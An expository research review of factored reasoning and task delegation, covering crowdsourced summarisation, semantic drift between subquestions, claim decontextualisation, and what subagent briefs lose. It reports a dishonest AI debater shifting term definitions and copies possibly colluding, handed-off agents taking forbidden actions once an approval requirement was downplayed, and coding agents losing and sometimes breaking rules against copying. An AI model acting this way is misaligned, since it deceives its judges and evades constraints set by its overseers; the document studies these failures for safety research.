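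Experienced freelancers who had read or watched everything supplied the reference ranking. Verroios and Bernstein compared the context trees with workers who saw four consecutive passages and no summary. For the 104-minute film, the context trees picked out the most important scenes with three to four times the precision of these workers, for lists of up to eight scenes. For the story, the advantage averaged about 50% for lists of up to 11. Both times, the context trees came close to matching workers who read or watched the whole thing. The freelancers and the context tree both ranked the snow scene in their top five, but that scene has a burning man in it, so it might have been kept in the summaries anyway.

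In another test, workers saw the top summary but not the layers in between. This did about as well as the full method for the story but clearly worse for the film, since a short summary of a film leaves out a lot of plot. So one paragraph of background may be enough for a simple case, but a longer case needs background at several levels of detail.

Verroios and Bernstein spent 210 dollars on the context tree for the film, compared with 80 dollars for workers who watched the whole film and 60 dollars for those who saw isolated parts. At this length it was cheaper to let people see everything, so the method makes sense only for material too long for that. The person who commissions the work also has to supply a standard name for each main character so that the summaries fit together. In the terrorist plot, knowing which names belonged to the same person was a large part of the missing context.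 The researchers resampled the ratings many times but built the summaries only once for each work, so their figures don't measure how much the result depends on who writes the summaries.

*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), by Nathan Hahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, goes further and lets a computer program maintain the overview. Workers gather information for small parts of a question such as "How do I unclog my bathroom drain?" The program sorts what they find, hands out new tasks accordingly, and builds a structure for the final article. In earlier systems, a supervisor usually had to choose that structure at the start, often without knowing much about the subject, according to *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), Carnegie Mellon's own account of the project. The parent node in the bus example had the same problem.

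The researchers produced articles on 11 questions, at about $100 each, and paid reviewers to compare them with web pages that included the top five Google results. The reviewers generally rated the articles significantly higher. According to Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016), the two exceptions were about travel, where commercial websites put a lot of effort into their guides. This is good evidence that people who each see only a part can produce a coherent article, but weaker evidence that the article is correct, since readers can prefer it without checking whether its parts are consistent. The questions also divide fairly naturally, because someone can look up one way of unclogging a drain without knowing about the others.

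### What small experiments can show about large trees

Ought's thought experiment about copies of a person involves 250,000 hours of work, roughly 5,000 times as much as the whole relay. The film-review trees had only two layers. Neither the relay nor the film-review experiment directly tested whether a very large tree would work, and it is not obvious whether such small experiments make the approach look better or worse than it would be at that scale.

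A larger tree has more steps that can fail. At depth 2, trees averaged 4.2 steps, and the judges accepted 42% of the true claims. If steps pass or fail independently, each step in an argument for a true claim passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a 20-step argument would pass less than 2% of the time under the weakest-link rule. The hope behind factored evaluation is that the steps in a bigger tree are smaller and easier, so each one passes more often. Ought expected a tree of depth 5 to reliably settle more claims than a tree of depth 2, but the experiment showed no clear improvement even between depths 1 and 2.

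A supporter of factored reasoning can reply that failures in such small experiments are weak evidence. The trees that matter would be far larger, and could use tested strategies for splitting up questions and stored answers to earlier ones. The relay players were beginners, and they were already inventing better ways to take notes after a few rounds. This reply is reasonable, and it implies that a success in a small experiment would be stronger evidence than a failure. But it also makes the idea hard to test with people. If no affordable human experiment could count against the idea, support for it has to come from other kinds of evidence.

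I think the experiments are more useful for identifying causes of failure than for estimating how often factored reasoning works. Some of these causes should matter less as the workers improve. A language model doesn't need ten minutes to read ten pages, and it is unlikely to enter "goode" as an explanation. Better workers would also catch more gaps like the one in the argument about the Chinese ban. But they would help little in the high-school activists example, because even a perfect judge with the same two quotes would think the claim was probably true. That problem will remain as long as the evidence against a claim is spread over more text than any one node sees, unless someone finds it and passes it on.

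The experiments may also understate the difficulty, because participants often knew more than a strict tree would allow. The workers on the terrorist plot knew the root question. Many of Ought's judges saw several steps of the same tree, though Ought asked them about this and excluded judgments they said it had affected. Ought's employees also wrote the root claims. They were told to choose claims that suited trees of depth 2 and had to stay close to the text of the review. Judges might well find it harder to assess claims that someone else had chosen, about material that needs more interpretation.

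## How do terms change meaning between a question and its subquestions?

Judges in the film-review experiment took "kids" to mean teenagers because the quotes they saw did not reveal that the reviewer was insulting adults. What a word refers to depends on the context in which someone reads it. Write m(t, c) for the meaning of a text t in a context c. Semantic drift occurs when two nodes read the same text in different contexts and give it different meanings:

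m(t, c₁) ≠ m(t, c₂)

Terms are likely to change meaning because whoever writes a subquestion already knows what its words refer to, and has little reason to notice that the subquestion doesn't make this clear.

### Where meanings come apart

The easiest problem to notice is a word with nothing to refer to, such as "it" when a helper receives only "How much would it cost?" Language models produce such questions. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* gives the example "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it, and *Decomposition-Driven Multi-Table Retrieval and Reasoning for Numerical Question Answering* (2026) lists missing key information as a common fault when a model splits a question directly. Phrases that look complete are riskier. If the city has two depots and a helper's documents mention only one, the helper will not notice that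 "the depot" is ambiguous.

Time and place often go unstated too. "All taxes must be paid by April 15" is true in the United States and false in many other countries. A helper might give the price of an electric bus in today's money when the parent needs the price in 2030. Units can also go unstated. If a helper reports a bus's range as 150, meaning miles, the parent might reject the bus for a daily route of 200 kilometres, even though it could cover about 241 kilometres.

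People in different fields set different thresholds for words such as "safe", "effective" and "reliable". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two AI agents handle a power cut. The agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer at risk of a cascading failure but cannot yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a surge in demand. A single model can also use the same term in different senses. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a model might interpret "equality" as equal treatment under formal rules for one user and as equality of opportunity for another.

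In a deep tree, nodes may also reword a question at each level, so the text changes as well as the context. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a chain of agents that turned a product report into an advertisement. The agents interpreted, wrote and polished the material in turn, and later agents could not see the original report. GPT-5 compared the advertisement with the report and scored the drift in meaning from 1 to 10. The researchers found drift across all the product reports they tested. The test was demanding because the agents had not been told to preserve the meaning, and advertising tends to exaggerate.

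### Two correct answers and a false conclusion

In the bus example, 30 of the 100 buses belong to a private company. Suppose that the council wants to know about all 100, and that one node asks whether manufacturers can deliver "the buses" by 2032. The helper has the city's list of its own vehicles, which contains 70 buses. Manufacturers can supply 15 a year for five years, or 75 in total, so the helper answers yes. Another helper, asked whether "the buses" and their chargers would cost at most 60 million, has a plan of the depot where all 100 park. This helper arrives at 58 million and also answers yes. The parent now has an argument:

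1. Manufacturers can deliver the buses by 2032.
2. The buses and their chargers cost at most 60 million.
3. So the city can replace its 100 buses by 2032 for at most 60 million.

Both premises are true as the helpers understood them, but the conclusion is false. If "the buses" means all 100, manufacturers will be 25 short and the first premise fails. If it means the city's own 70, both premises hold but don't answer the council's question.

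Logicians call this fallacy equivocation. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) defines it as using an ambiguous word or phrase in more than one sense within the same argument, and *Missci* (2024) describes a version in which a term means one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion. In a stock example, a feather is light, what is light cannot be dark, and so a feather cannot be dark. A person who equivocates can usually see both uses of the word. In a tree, each helper uses the term in only one sense, so neither has equivocated. The parent sees both answers, but the term looks the same in each. The mismatch would be obvious if the first answer read "Manufacturers can deliver the 70 buses that the city owns by 2032."

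### Making a sentence stand alone

Researchers who work on search and fact-checking have studied this kind of rewriting under the name decontextualisation. *Get the gist?* (2023) credits the term to Parikh and colleagues (2020), and the standard definition to a paper from the following year. In that paper, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, require the rewritten sentence s′ to be understandable with no context and to have the same truth conditions as the original sentence s had in its context c. In the notation above, with ∅ for an empty context:

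m(s′, ∅) = m(s, c)

In one example, a sentence mentions "their best result thus far", and the rewrite replaces "their" with the name of the Croatian national football team and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". Other rewrites expand a partial name, remove a word such as "therefore", or add a phrase that limits the whole sentence to one event.

Choi and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they could stand alone. About 30% already did, more than 60% needed edits, and roughly 10% depended too heavily on the surrounding text to be rewritten this way. The material was favourable, because the researchers chose sentences so that about 90% could stand alone, with edits if needed, after a pilot study showed that news and fiction were much harder. Even on Wikipedia, the pilot annotators marked 10 to 20% of examples as needing the full document.

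Two of the researchers then judged 100 sentences that human annotators and a language model had each edited. They rated 67.5% of the model's rewrites and 78.5% of the human ones as correct and sufficient. The model's score dates from 2021 and probably understates what current models can do. The human score is harder to discount because the annotators could see the whole article, though some of their apparent failures may only reflect different views about what a reader already knows.

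The definition also covers only what a sentence states, not what it implies, and a node might need both. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, a reply about the team's best result implies that it hasn't, but the definition doesn't require the rewritten sentence to preserve that implication. Choi and colleagues also assume that the reader shares the writer's time, place and culture, so they leave "thus far" unchanged. Nodes that run within the same minute can safely leave the date out, but an answer needs one if the tree stores it and reuses it a year later.

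### How much context is enough?

A rewrite can also add too much detail. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, consider the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The source text was about a Swedish footballer, but a checker might confirm the claim with a document about someone else of the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Also adding her date of birth and her club makes the claim harder to check, because few documents mention all of these details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a claim to identify its subject uniquely with as little extra information as possible. If several rewrites do this, they prefer the one that the most documents fully support.

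They used claims from ChatGPT answers to measure the harm from adding too much to a claim. In one case, a rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" also described the album as a compilation. A document that confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation supports the original claim but not the rewrite, so a checker would reject a correct date. The researchers generated documents with such gaps and inspected the claims whose verdicts changed. This problem occurred in 1.7% of the 812 claims with a prompt that discouraged additions, and in 9.6% with a simpler prompt. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so even the lower rate could produce an error in many answers.

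For the opposite problem, they used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, rested on evidence about the right person. They also inspected 25 of the rewritten claims by hand.

| Form of the claim | Average words | Correct verdicts | Right amount of context | Too much | Still ambiguous |
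|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original short claim | 7.6 | 68.7% | – | – | – |
| Rewrite with a simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Rewrite with a restrictive prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 15.0 | 74.7% | 52% | 24% | 24% |

All three rewrites helped, and the simple prompt produced the most correct verdicts even though it added too much context to over half of the inspected claims. Gunjal and Durrett's method, which first asks a model whether several people share the name and then adds a distinguishing detail, best balanced adding enough context against adding too much. About half of its claims still had too much or too little, though with only 25 claims, each one moves the percentages by four points. Even after the best of the three rewrites, the checker accepted 61% of the unsupported claims, compared with 78% before any rewriting.

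Metropolitansky and Larson argue in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) that people cannot reliably judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. On their account, missing context matters when restoring it would change the verdict. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast, a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and wrongly call the claim false. A claim that "the court" stopped the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete, but it can only refer to one court.

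To apply this test, they had GPT-4o write a version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts. They tried four ways of extracting claims and two search engines. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the combination. Some other claims got the right verdict from evidence about the wrong thing, such as a document about a building architect supporting a claim about the "architect" of a policy. Counting these as failures too, Claimify, the researchers' own method, did well on about 80.5% of claims and its three rivals on 78 to 79%. The gap between the methods is small compared with the roughly one-fifth of claims on which each fell short. A few of the verdicts may have differed because of noise in the search results, since each version of a claim was searched separately.

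In the newer *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep a claim's context without tying it so tightly to the claim. Their example is that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If a checker treats this as one claim, a wrong year makes all of it false, but shortening it to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the date and the territory. *TriQua* stores the population as the core fact and attaches the year and the territory as labelled qualifiers, so a checker can see all three and mark each separately. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for two earlier methods using the same model. The gain is modest, but a parent could easily use the format for subquestions, with the question first and the date, place and fleet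 listed below it.

Rewriting may not always be worthwhile. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that replacing "he" with a name may not help a checker that already has the right documents, and that it can introduce errors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees that the pieces of a claim preserve its truth.

### When a debater changes the definition

The drift described so far is accidental, but in AI debate a model may have a reason to cause it. Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who could not work out the answer alone, and they narrow the dispute until it is small enough for the judge to check. A dishonest debater can use a term in one sense in one branch of the argument and in a different sense in the next.

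Researchers at OpenAI encountered this in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles. They illustrated it with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims that there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges one of these counts, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. Each count is correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but then both ranges include 5, so the sum counts it twice.

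In a question about primes, the opponent can ask what "between" means. Ambiguity was harder to resolve in the physics debates. In a puzzle about an iceberg containing an air bubble, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice and the air or only to the ice, and the debaters had few characters to explain the difference. The judge couldn't simply penalise vagueness, because the honest debater sometimes had to be vague too.

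The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. A copy of the opponent without that memory doesn't know which branch is under attack, so it cannot choose the most convenient definition. The honest debater attacks the second count, which should be one, if the copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, and attacks the addition if the copy says it includes 5. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

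Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers suggested substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier point once the debater had committed to a definition. They reported that cross-examination looked promising in several examples but gave no success rate. The theoretical support is stronger. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, with cross-examination, a debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, while the verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. One debater writes out the computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that location. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies a related model in which the debaters argue about the probability of the next bit. Bits have a fixed meaning, so these results don't show that cross-examination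 would pin down an ordinary word like "displacement", which can be used in different senses.

Readers of the original proposal raised further problems. Honest copies might give different answers to an obscure question that has little to do with the debate, and dishonest copies might agree in advance to answer "yes" to everything. The method also requires the copy to forget the attack that followed its claim but remember the context in which it made the claim. Without that context, an honest copy could misread the term, just as a helper in a tree might, and the judge would wrongly see a contradiction.

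### How far one misreading spreads

A misunderstood term can also affect everything that depends on the answer. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 chains of arithmetic steps in which each step used an earlier result. They introduced a fault at the first step through the prompt and counted how many later steps went wrong. Faults they call latent or semantic caused errors in an average of 0.93 later steps in three-step chains, 1.85 in four-step chains, 2.80 in five-step chains, 3.63 in six-step chains and 4.67 in seven-step chains. A failed tool call caused no later errors at any length, because the model did the calculation without the tool.

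These averages are weaker evidence about semantic drift than the label suggests. They combine four faults: unclear instructions, corrupted context, conflicting outputs from subagents, and acting too early. None of these is a case of two nodes understanding a word differently, and a single model played all the parts. The last three faults spoiled every later step that the researchers' measure could count. This largely follows from the design, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a wrong number stays wrong when later steps build on it.

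Unclear instructions are the closest to semantic drift. In chains with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 later steps, they spoiled an average of 0.7, 1.4, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.7 of those steps, or about 60% to 75%. In a separate test, the model worked out the intended operation in about 30% of runs. If it spoiled every later step in the other runs, that would produce roughly this pattern. Longer chains had more steps for a misreading to spoil, but there is no sign that misreadings became more likely or harder to correct.

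Retrying did not help with corrupted context, conflicting outputs or premature action, because the fault was still in the prompt. Chen and colleagues also invited the model to detect and correct faults, including unclear instructions. It recovered in 67% of runs when they gave it the correct earlier value, but in only 8% when they didn't. A second attempt seems to need new information, which in a tree of subquestions has to come from another node.

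### Keeping terms fixed

A shared glossary can supply that information. It works best when the same terms appear in many branches and somebody knows in advance which ones will cause trouble. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events and approving only the terms on which they rarely disagree. The agents then reason with the approved terms and repeat the tests to detect later drift. This reduced disagreement by 72 to 96% in simulations but by 51% with fine-tuned language models. In the bus example, someone could similarly give both helpers a list of vehicles and ask which ones count as "the buses". This would reveal their disagreement about the company's 30 before either had calculated anything.

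Agents also need to use the same version of the glossary. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial system that had no way to ensure this. Its agents could also call one machine area "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", so a program that compared only the words would treat it as three places.

The parent can also copy the relevant definitions into each subquestion. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) prompts a model to split up forecasting questions, telling it that the colleagues who will answer "don't know the top-level question" and asking for background and exact resolution criteria with every subquestion. The helper then doesn't have to look up definitions, as it would if it were given pointers to them. But every subquestion gets longer, and the parent will define only the terms that it recognises as ambiguous.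 It also has to copy the definitions word for word, since a paraphrase can change the meaning.

A helper can instead send a question back to the parent. Similarly, Claimify checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on a sentence's meaning, given the context, and if not, it extracts no claims from the sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise Gunjal and Durrett's method for forcing the model to choose a meaning and for letting it rely on what it learned in training. However, Claimify also discards the clear parts of a sentence it can't interpret. In a tree, each question to the parent adds a delay, and the helper with the list of 70 buses has no reason to ask one.

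For that helper, it is safer to require every answer to include the meaning used, such as "yes, for the 70 buses on the city's own list". This takes a few words and works even if nobody noticed the ambiguity beforehand. The parent can then compare the two answers and see that they concern different fleets. But if the council hasn't decided whether the company's buses count, no definition in the tree can settle the matter, and someone has to ask the council.

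## What is lost when a subquestion does not say what its answer is for?

A subquestion can specify the right buses, year and currency and still produce an answer that nobody can use. A helper who doesn't know what the answer is for has to guess how precise to be, what to report without being asked, when to stop, which findings would change the decision, and which uses of the answer are off limits.

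### What the purpose changes

Suppose the council's limit for a plan is 60 million, and a helper estimates that the city's new buses will cost between 35 and 45 million. If everything else in the plan costs 10 million, the total is 45 to 55 million, which is within the limit, so the estimate needs no more work. If everything else costs 20 million, the total is 55 to 65 million, and the same estimate is too wide to show whether the plan is within the limit.

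In general, if the buses cost between L and U million and everything else costs R million, the estimate settles the question only when

U + R ≤ 60 or L + R > 60

A range of 35 to 45 million is enough only if R is at most 15 or more than 25. Otherwise the helper has to narrow the range, and can use the purpose to decide where to start. When R is 20, the council needs to know only whether the buses cost more than 40 million. A helper who knows this can stop as soon as the whole range is on one side of 40 million, even if the range is still wide. The helper can also concentrate on whatever might move the estimate across that threshold, such as battery prices, and ignore the cost of the seats.

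The parent often can't supply R, because another node is still working on the chargers. It can still explain that the limit of 60 million covers everything, and ask for the range and what would narrow it. In some designs, called contract-first decomposition, before delegating anything the parent must state how it will judge the result.

A helper also comes across facts that nobody asked about. While pricing buses, it might learn of a national grant that pays a fifth of the cost of electric buses ordered before 2028. A helper that knows about the council's limit will mention the grant, but one that thinks the figure is for an insurance policy has no reason to. A manufacturer might also offer a low price if the council keeps it secret. The condition doesn't affect the total, so a helper that reports only the price answers correctly, but another node may then print that price in a public report.

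### The brief as the only channel

In many systems built from language models, a main agent hands parts of its task to subagents, and each subagent has only the information in its brief. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which answers obscure questions by searching the web. Each subagent is a fresh copy of the same model. It has no access to the main agent's earlier work and cannot start subagents of its own, and the main agent receives only its final report. When a brief contained just a simple instruction, subagents tended to search aimlessly or look up facts the main agent had already confirmed.

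The system's instructions therefore tell the main agent to treat each subagent as a collaborator who has just joined the investigation. The brief should cover:

- what to investigate, what evidence would be useful, and what result to send back
- why the subtask matters to the larger question
- what the main agent has already established, and what remains uncertain
- which leads it has tried or ruled out
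- where the evidence is weak or contradictory

The main agent also has to keep confirmed facts separate from hypotheses. Subagents must cite a source for every important conclusion so that the main agent can check it.

It is still easy to leave the purpose out by accident. The function that starts a subagent takes two pieces of text, a "prompt" and a "goal", but the subagent receives only the prompt. The goal is a label for the report when it comes back, so if the main agent explains the purpose only under "goal", the explanation does not reach the subagent.

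One of the example questions asks for an Australian motorway that fits seven clues, including that its lead builders had earlier completed the first section of a national rail upgrade. The main agent sent three subagents to research different groups of clues, and all three returned the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The clue about the builders didn't quite fit, so before answering, the main agent sent two more subagents to check that clue and the one about funding. By then it could include a candidate answer and a specific doubt in a brief, which it couldn't do at the start.

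Tongyi DeepResearch, a small open model with 30 billion parameters, never started a subagent, even when its instructions encouraged it to. Lan and colleagues ran models with these instructions, kept the main-agent records that ended in a correct answer, along with some of the matching subagent records, and trained the small model to imitate both. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 43.4% to 68.1%.

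Better briefs probably explain only part of this gain, because the trained model also improved at working alone. With delegation switched off, it scored 52.0% on a sample of 200 questions, compared with 43.5% for the original model. The researchers also tested the instructions without any training, using DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model. It scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with subagents available but no advice on using them, and 57.7% with the full instructions. But those instructions also encouraged more delegation and required citations, and the researchers did not test the briefs separately.

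### Conditions that disappear in a handoff

The manufacturer's secret price is a fact that comes with a limit on its use. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such limits when one agent summarises a conversation for another. They wrote 36 scenarios in fields such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. The conversations contained facts that the next agent needed, along with private details and remarks such as "for the coordinator only".

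A judge model gave each remark 1 point if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. The average score was about 0.80 with no length limit on the summaries and about 0.57 with a 25-word limit. The facts the next agent needed survived almost completely in both cases. How well a summary kept the facts was almost uncorrelated with how well it kept the remarks, so a parent cannot check one and assume the other.

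The wording of a limit affected how often the next agent disclosed private details. When the details came with a vague remark such as "use discretion", the agent disclosed them in 73%, 50% or 38% of cases, depending on the model. With an explicit prohibition, the rate was below 15% for all three models. A list of permitted audiences worked best, with no leaks in 48 tests on each of the two main models. When the researchers put the wrong audiences on the list, however, the details leaked in 44 of 48 tests. The correct lists came from the researchers' answer key, so it is unclear how often an agent could write a correct one itself.

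A condition can also remain in the handoff but stop having any effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that nobody may send until a security review approves it. A reviewer notes that the approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

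The researchers took 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened a condition in this way, and ran each twice. The next agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time, but never did so after they added a full description of the condition, which stated that the agent must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. In a related comparison, the instruction to stop alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, whereas stating only what was missing reduced them to 73.4%. The agent apparently needed to know what the missing approval meant for its next action.

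These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The tasks were artificial, some handoffs came from setups designed to downplay the condition, and the next agent was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. When the researchers told it to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6% with the same handoffs. This precaution is easy to add, but it works only if somebody has anticipated this kind of condition.

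Similar losses occur when a single agent summarises its own work. Many coding agents do this when their context is nearly full and then continue from the summary alone, so the summary works like a brief. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild an existing program under three rules. The agents could not copy the original, use the internet, or submit a program derived from the original. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary omitted a rule, nothing restored it in the next. The agents had been explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and the older GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

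Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the users' requirements for features, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the rules. Test scores may not reveal this loss, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they had to summarise often or rarely. Some agents did break the rules, but they had started before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why they began.

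Agents that work from a summary can also fail to stop when they should. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared them with agents that had the full history at the same point in a task. When the right move was to finish without further comment, the agents with a summary more often carried on or added unnecessary content.

Even a helper that is told what its answer is for may not recognise which information is relevant. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes chains of agents in which each one learns something about an artificial world and leaves a note for the next. Some rules of that world took several agents to work out. The notes contained conclusions but left out observations that no single agent could interpret yet, so later agents could not combine those observations with their own. Longer notes helped, but rewording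 the request for a note did not. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, and the same writers did far better when they could read the original record. In the bus example, the helper with the grid operator's letter may know all about the council's budget and still not report the 4 megawatts, because it has never seen how much power the chargers draw.

### When inherited context is out of date

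One response to these losses is to give every helper the parent's entire context, but that context can include conclusions the parent has since abandoned. Suppose the parent first assumes that everything except the buses will cost 10 million and later corrects this to 20 million. A helper that works from the first figure will treat a range of 35 to 45 million as precise enough and stop too early.

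In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) measured how much harm such leftovers do. They gave small language models problems such as adding up amounts, always with enough evidence to find the answer. Each model attempted the problems with the evidence alone, with a correct conclusion from earlier work added, and with both that conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one added.

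| Model size (parameters) | Evidence only | With correct conclusion | With correct conclusion and 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% |

The correct conclusion helped every model, but the outdated copies cancelled this benefit for the smallest model and left the 1.7-billion-parameter model worse off than if it had inherited nothing. The two larger models mostly ignored the outdated copies, but only because they could compare them with the correct conclusion. When the researchers removed the correct conclusion, all four models chose the outdated one 69% to 97% of the time, even though the evidence they had was enough to show it was wrong.

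Few real contexts repeat a mistake 32 times, but in a version where the parent model wrote the notes itself, a single outdated copy was enough to make the 1.7-billion-parameter model do significantly worse than it did with the evidence alone. It is uncertain how far this applies to the leading models, which are far larger than any in the study. Passing on only the correct conclusion was the best policy on average, but the researchers knew which conclusion was correct, and a real parent might not be able to identify it. When a parent can identify a conclusion it has revised, it should probably state the revision in the brief, for example by writing that everything else will cost 20 million and that this replaces an earlier estimate of 10 million. The helper can then recognise the old figure if it appears elsewhere.

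### What training can replace

Some systems do well even though their subagents see very little. In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) had models solve competition mathematics problems in contexts of only 8,000 tokens, or word fragments. The main agent could send tasks to up to six subagents, each of which saw only the text of its own task. At first, a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 37.1% of the problems alone but only 16.2% when it had to delegate. After training, it solved 47.3% by delegating. The original model solved 41.8% when it worked alone in a single context as large as all seven contexts combined.

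The training covered only the main agent's part of the work, and the model's score without delegation hardly changed, so most of the gain came from using subagents better rather than from improving at mathematics. The benefit was smaller outside mathematics. On a set of science questions, the trained model scored 24.1% with delegation, about the same as the original model's 23.6% without it.

This is weaker evidence against the need for context than it seems. The subagents never see the original problem directly, but the main agent's instructions warn it about this and tell it to include "the complete problem or all relevant context" in each task. Two of the three ways to look for a solution give every subagent the full problem. The third is to split the problem, and after training the model did this much less often on the competition problems. It still split artificial problems made of independent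 parts, such as two unrelated puzzles whose answers it had to add. The model seems to have learned, in part, when not to split a problem.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train every node in the tree, using the same model throughout. Each node earns a reward R that depends on its own success s, between 0 and 1, and on the average success of the helpers it started:

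R = s + λ × (average success of its helpers)

The number λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. If λ is 0.4 and one of a node's two helpers succeeds, the node earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 for solving its task. Because the bonus depends on an average, a node cannot increase it just by starting more helpers.

The trained agents solved problems too long for the model's context and problems much harder than those they had trained on, delegating up to ten levels deep. When subtasks could run at the same time, they finished up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent. One test was a crafting game, in which an agent makes objects from simpler ones. The game suits delegation well because a plank is the same whatever it is for, and a program can check whether the helper has made it.

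For most subquestions, an answer can be correct without being useful. If a judge scores each helper on the task as the parent worded it, the helper that returns 35 to 45 million has succeeded and the parent earns its bonus. Only the parent's own score suffers when the council still can't decide. This training therefore encourages the parent to ask better questions, but gives the helper little reason to work out what its answer is for. Gandhi and colleagues also allow for scoring helpers by the success of the root task when no one can judge the helpers' answers directly. That would reward useful answers, but it would also penalise a good helper for other nodes' mistakes.

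In both projects, training removes the need for written advice about when to delegate and what to put in a brief. But however much a helper has practised, someone still has to give it the facts of the particular case, such as the 20 million cost of the rest of this council's plan.

Training on task scores would also do little to teach a parent to include rules about secrecy or approval in its briefs. The mathematics problems have fixed answers, and a correct answer earns the full reward whether or not the parent passed on such a rule. The coding agents that left rules out of their summaries often lost no points for it.

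## Why can separately reasonable answers fail to fit together?

Even if every helper understands the terms of its subquestion, knows what the answer is for and makes no mistakes, the answers can be impossible to combine, because the best answer to one subquestion may depend on a decision made in another branch.

### Variables and constraints

A plan for the city's buses sets the values of many variables, such as the size of the batteries, the charging method, the number of chargers and the cost of each part. Constraints limit which values can go together. The plan can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. Splitting the task assigns each variable to a branch. A branch can check a constraint alone if it has all the variables involved, but no branch can do so when those variables are spread across several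 branches.

The budget is one such constraint. Suppose three branches propose spending 40 million on buses, 15 million on charging equipment and 12 million on building work. If V, E and B are these three costs, the council requires

V + E + B ≤ 60

Each proposal may be good value, but together they cost 67 million. The budget is a global constraint, a condition that the combined answer must meet and no branch can check alone.

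The charging method is an implicit choice, a decision that each branch makes without stating it and that other branches also need. The plan then contains several copies of what should be a single variable, and no subquestion requires them to be equal. The 40 million for buses might be based on depot charging, and the 15 million for equipment on roadside charging. The parent can find the overspend by adding three numbers, but it can find this mismatch only if the answers include their assumptions.

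### How often would branches agree by chance?

Suppose that k branches choose independently from the same options, and that each picks option i with probability pᵢ. The probability that all of them pick option i is pᵢ multiplied by itself k times, so

P(all agree) = Σ pᵢᵏ

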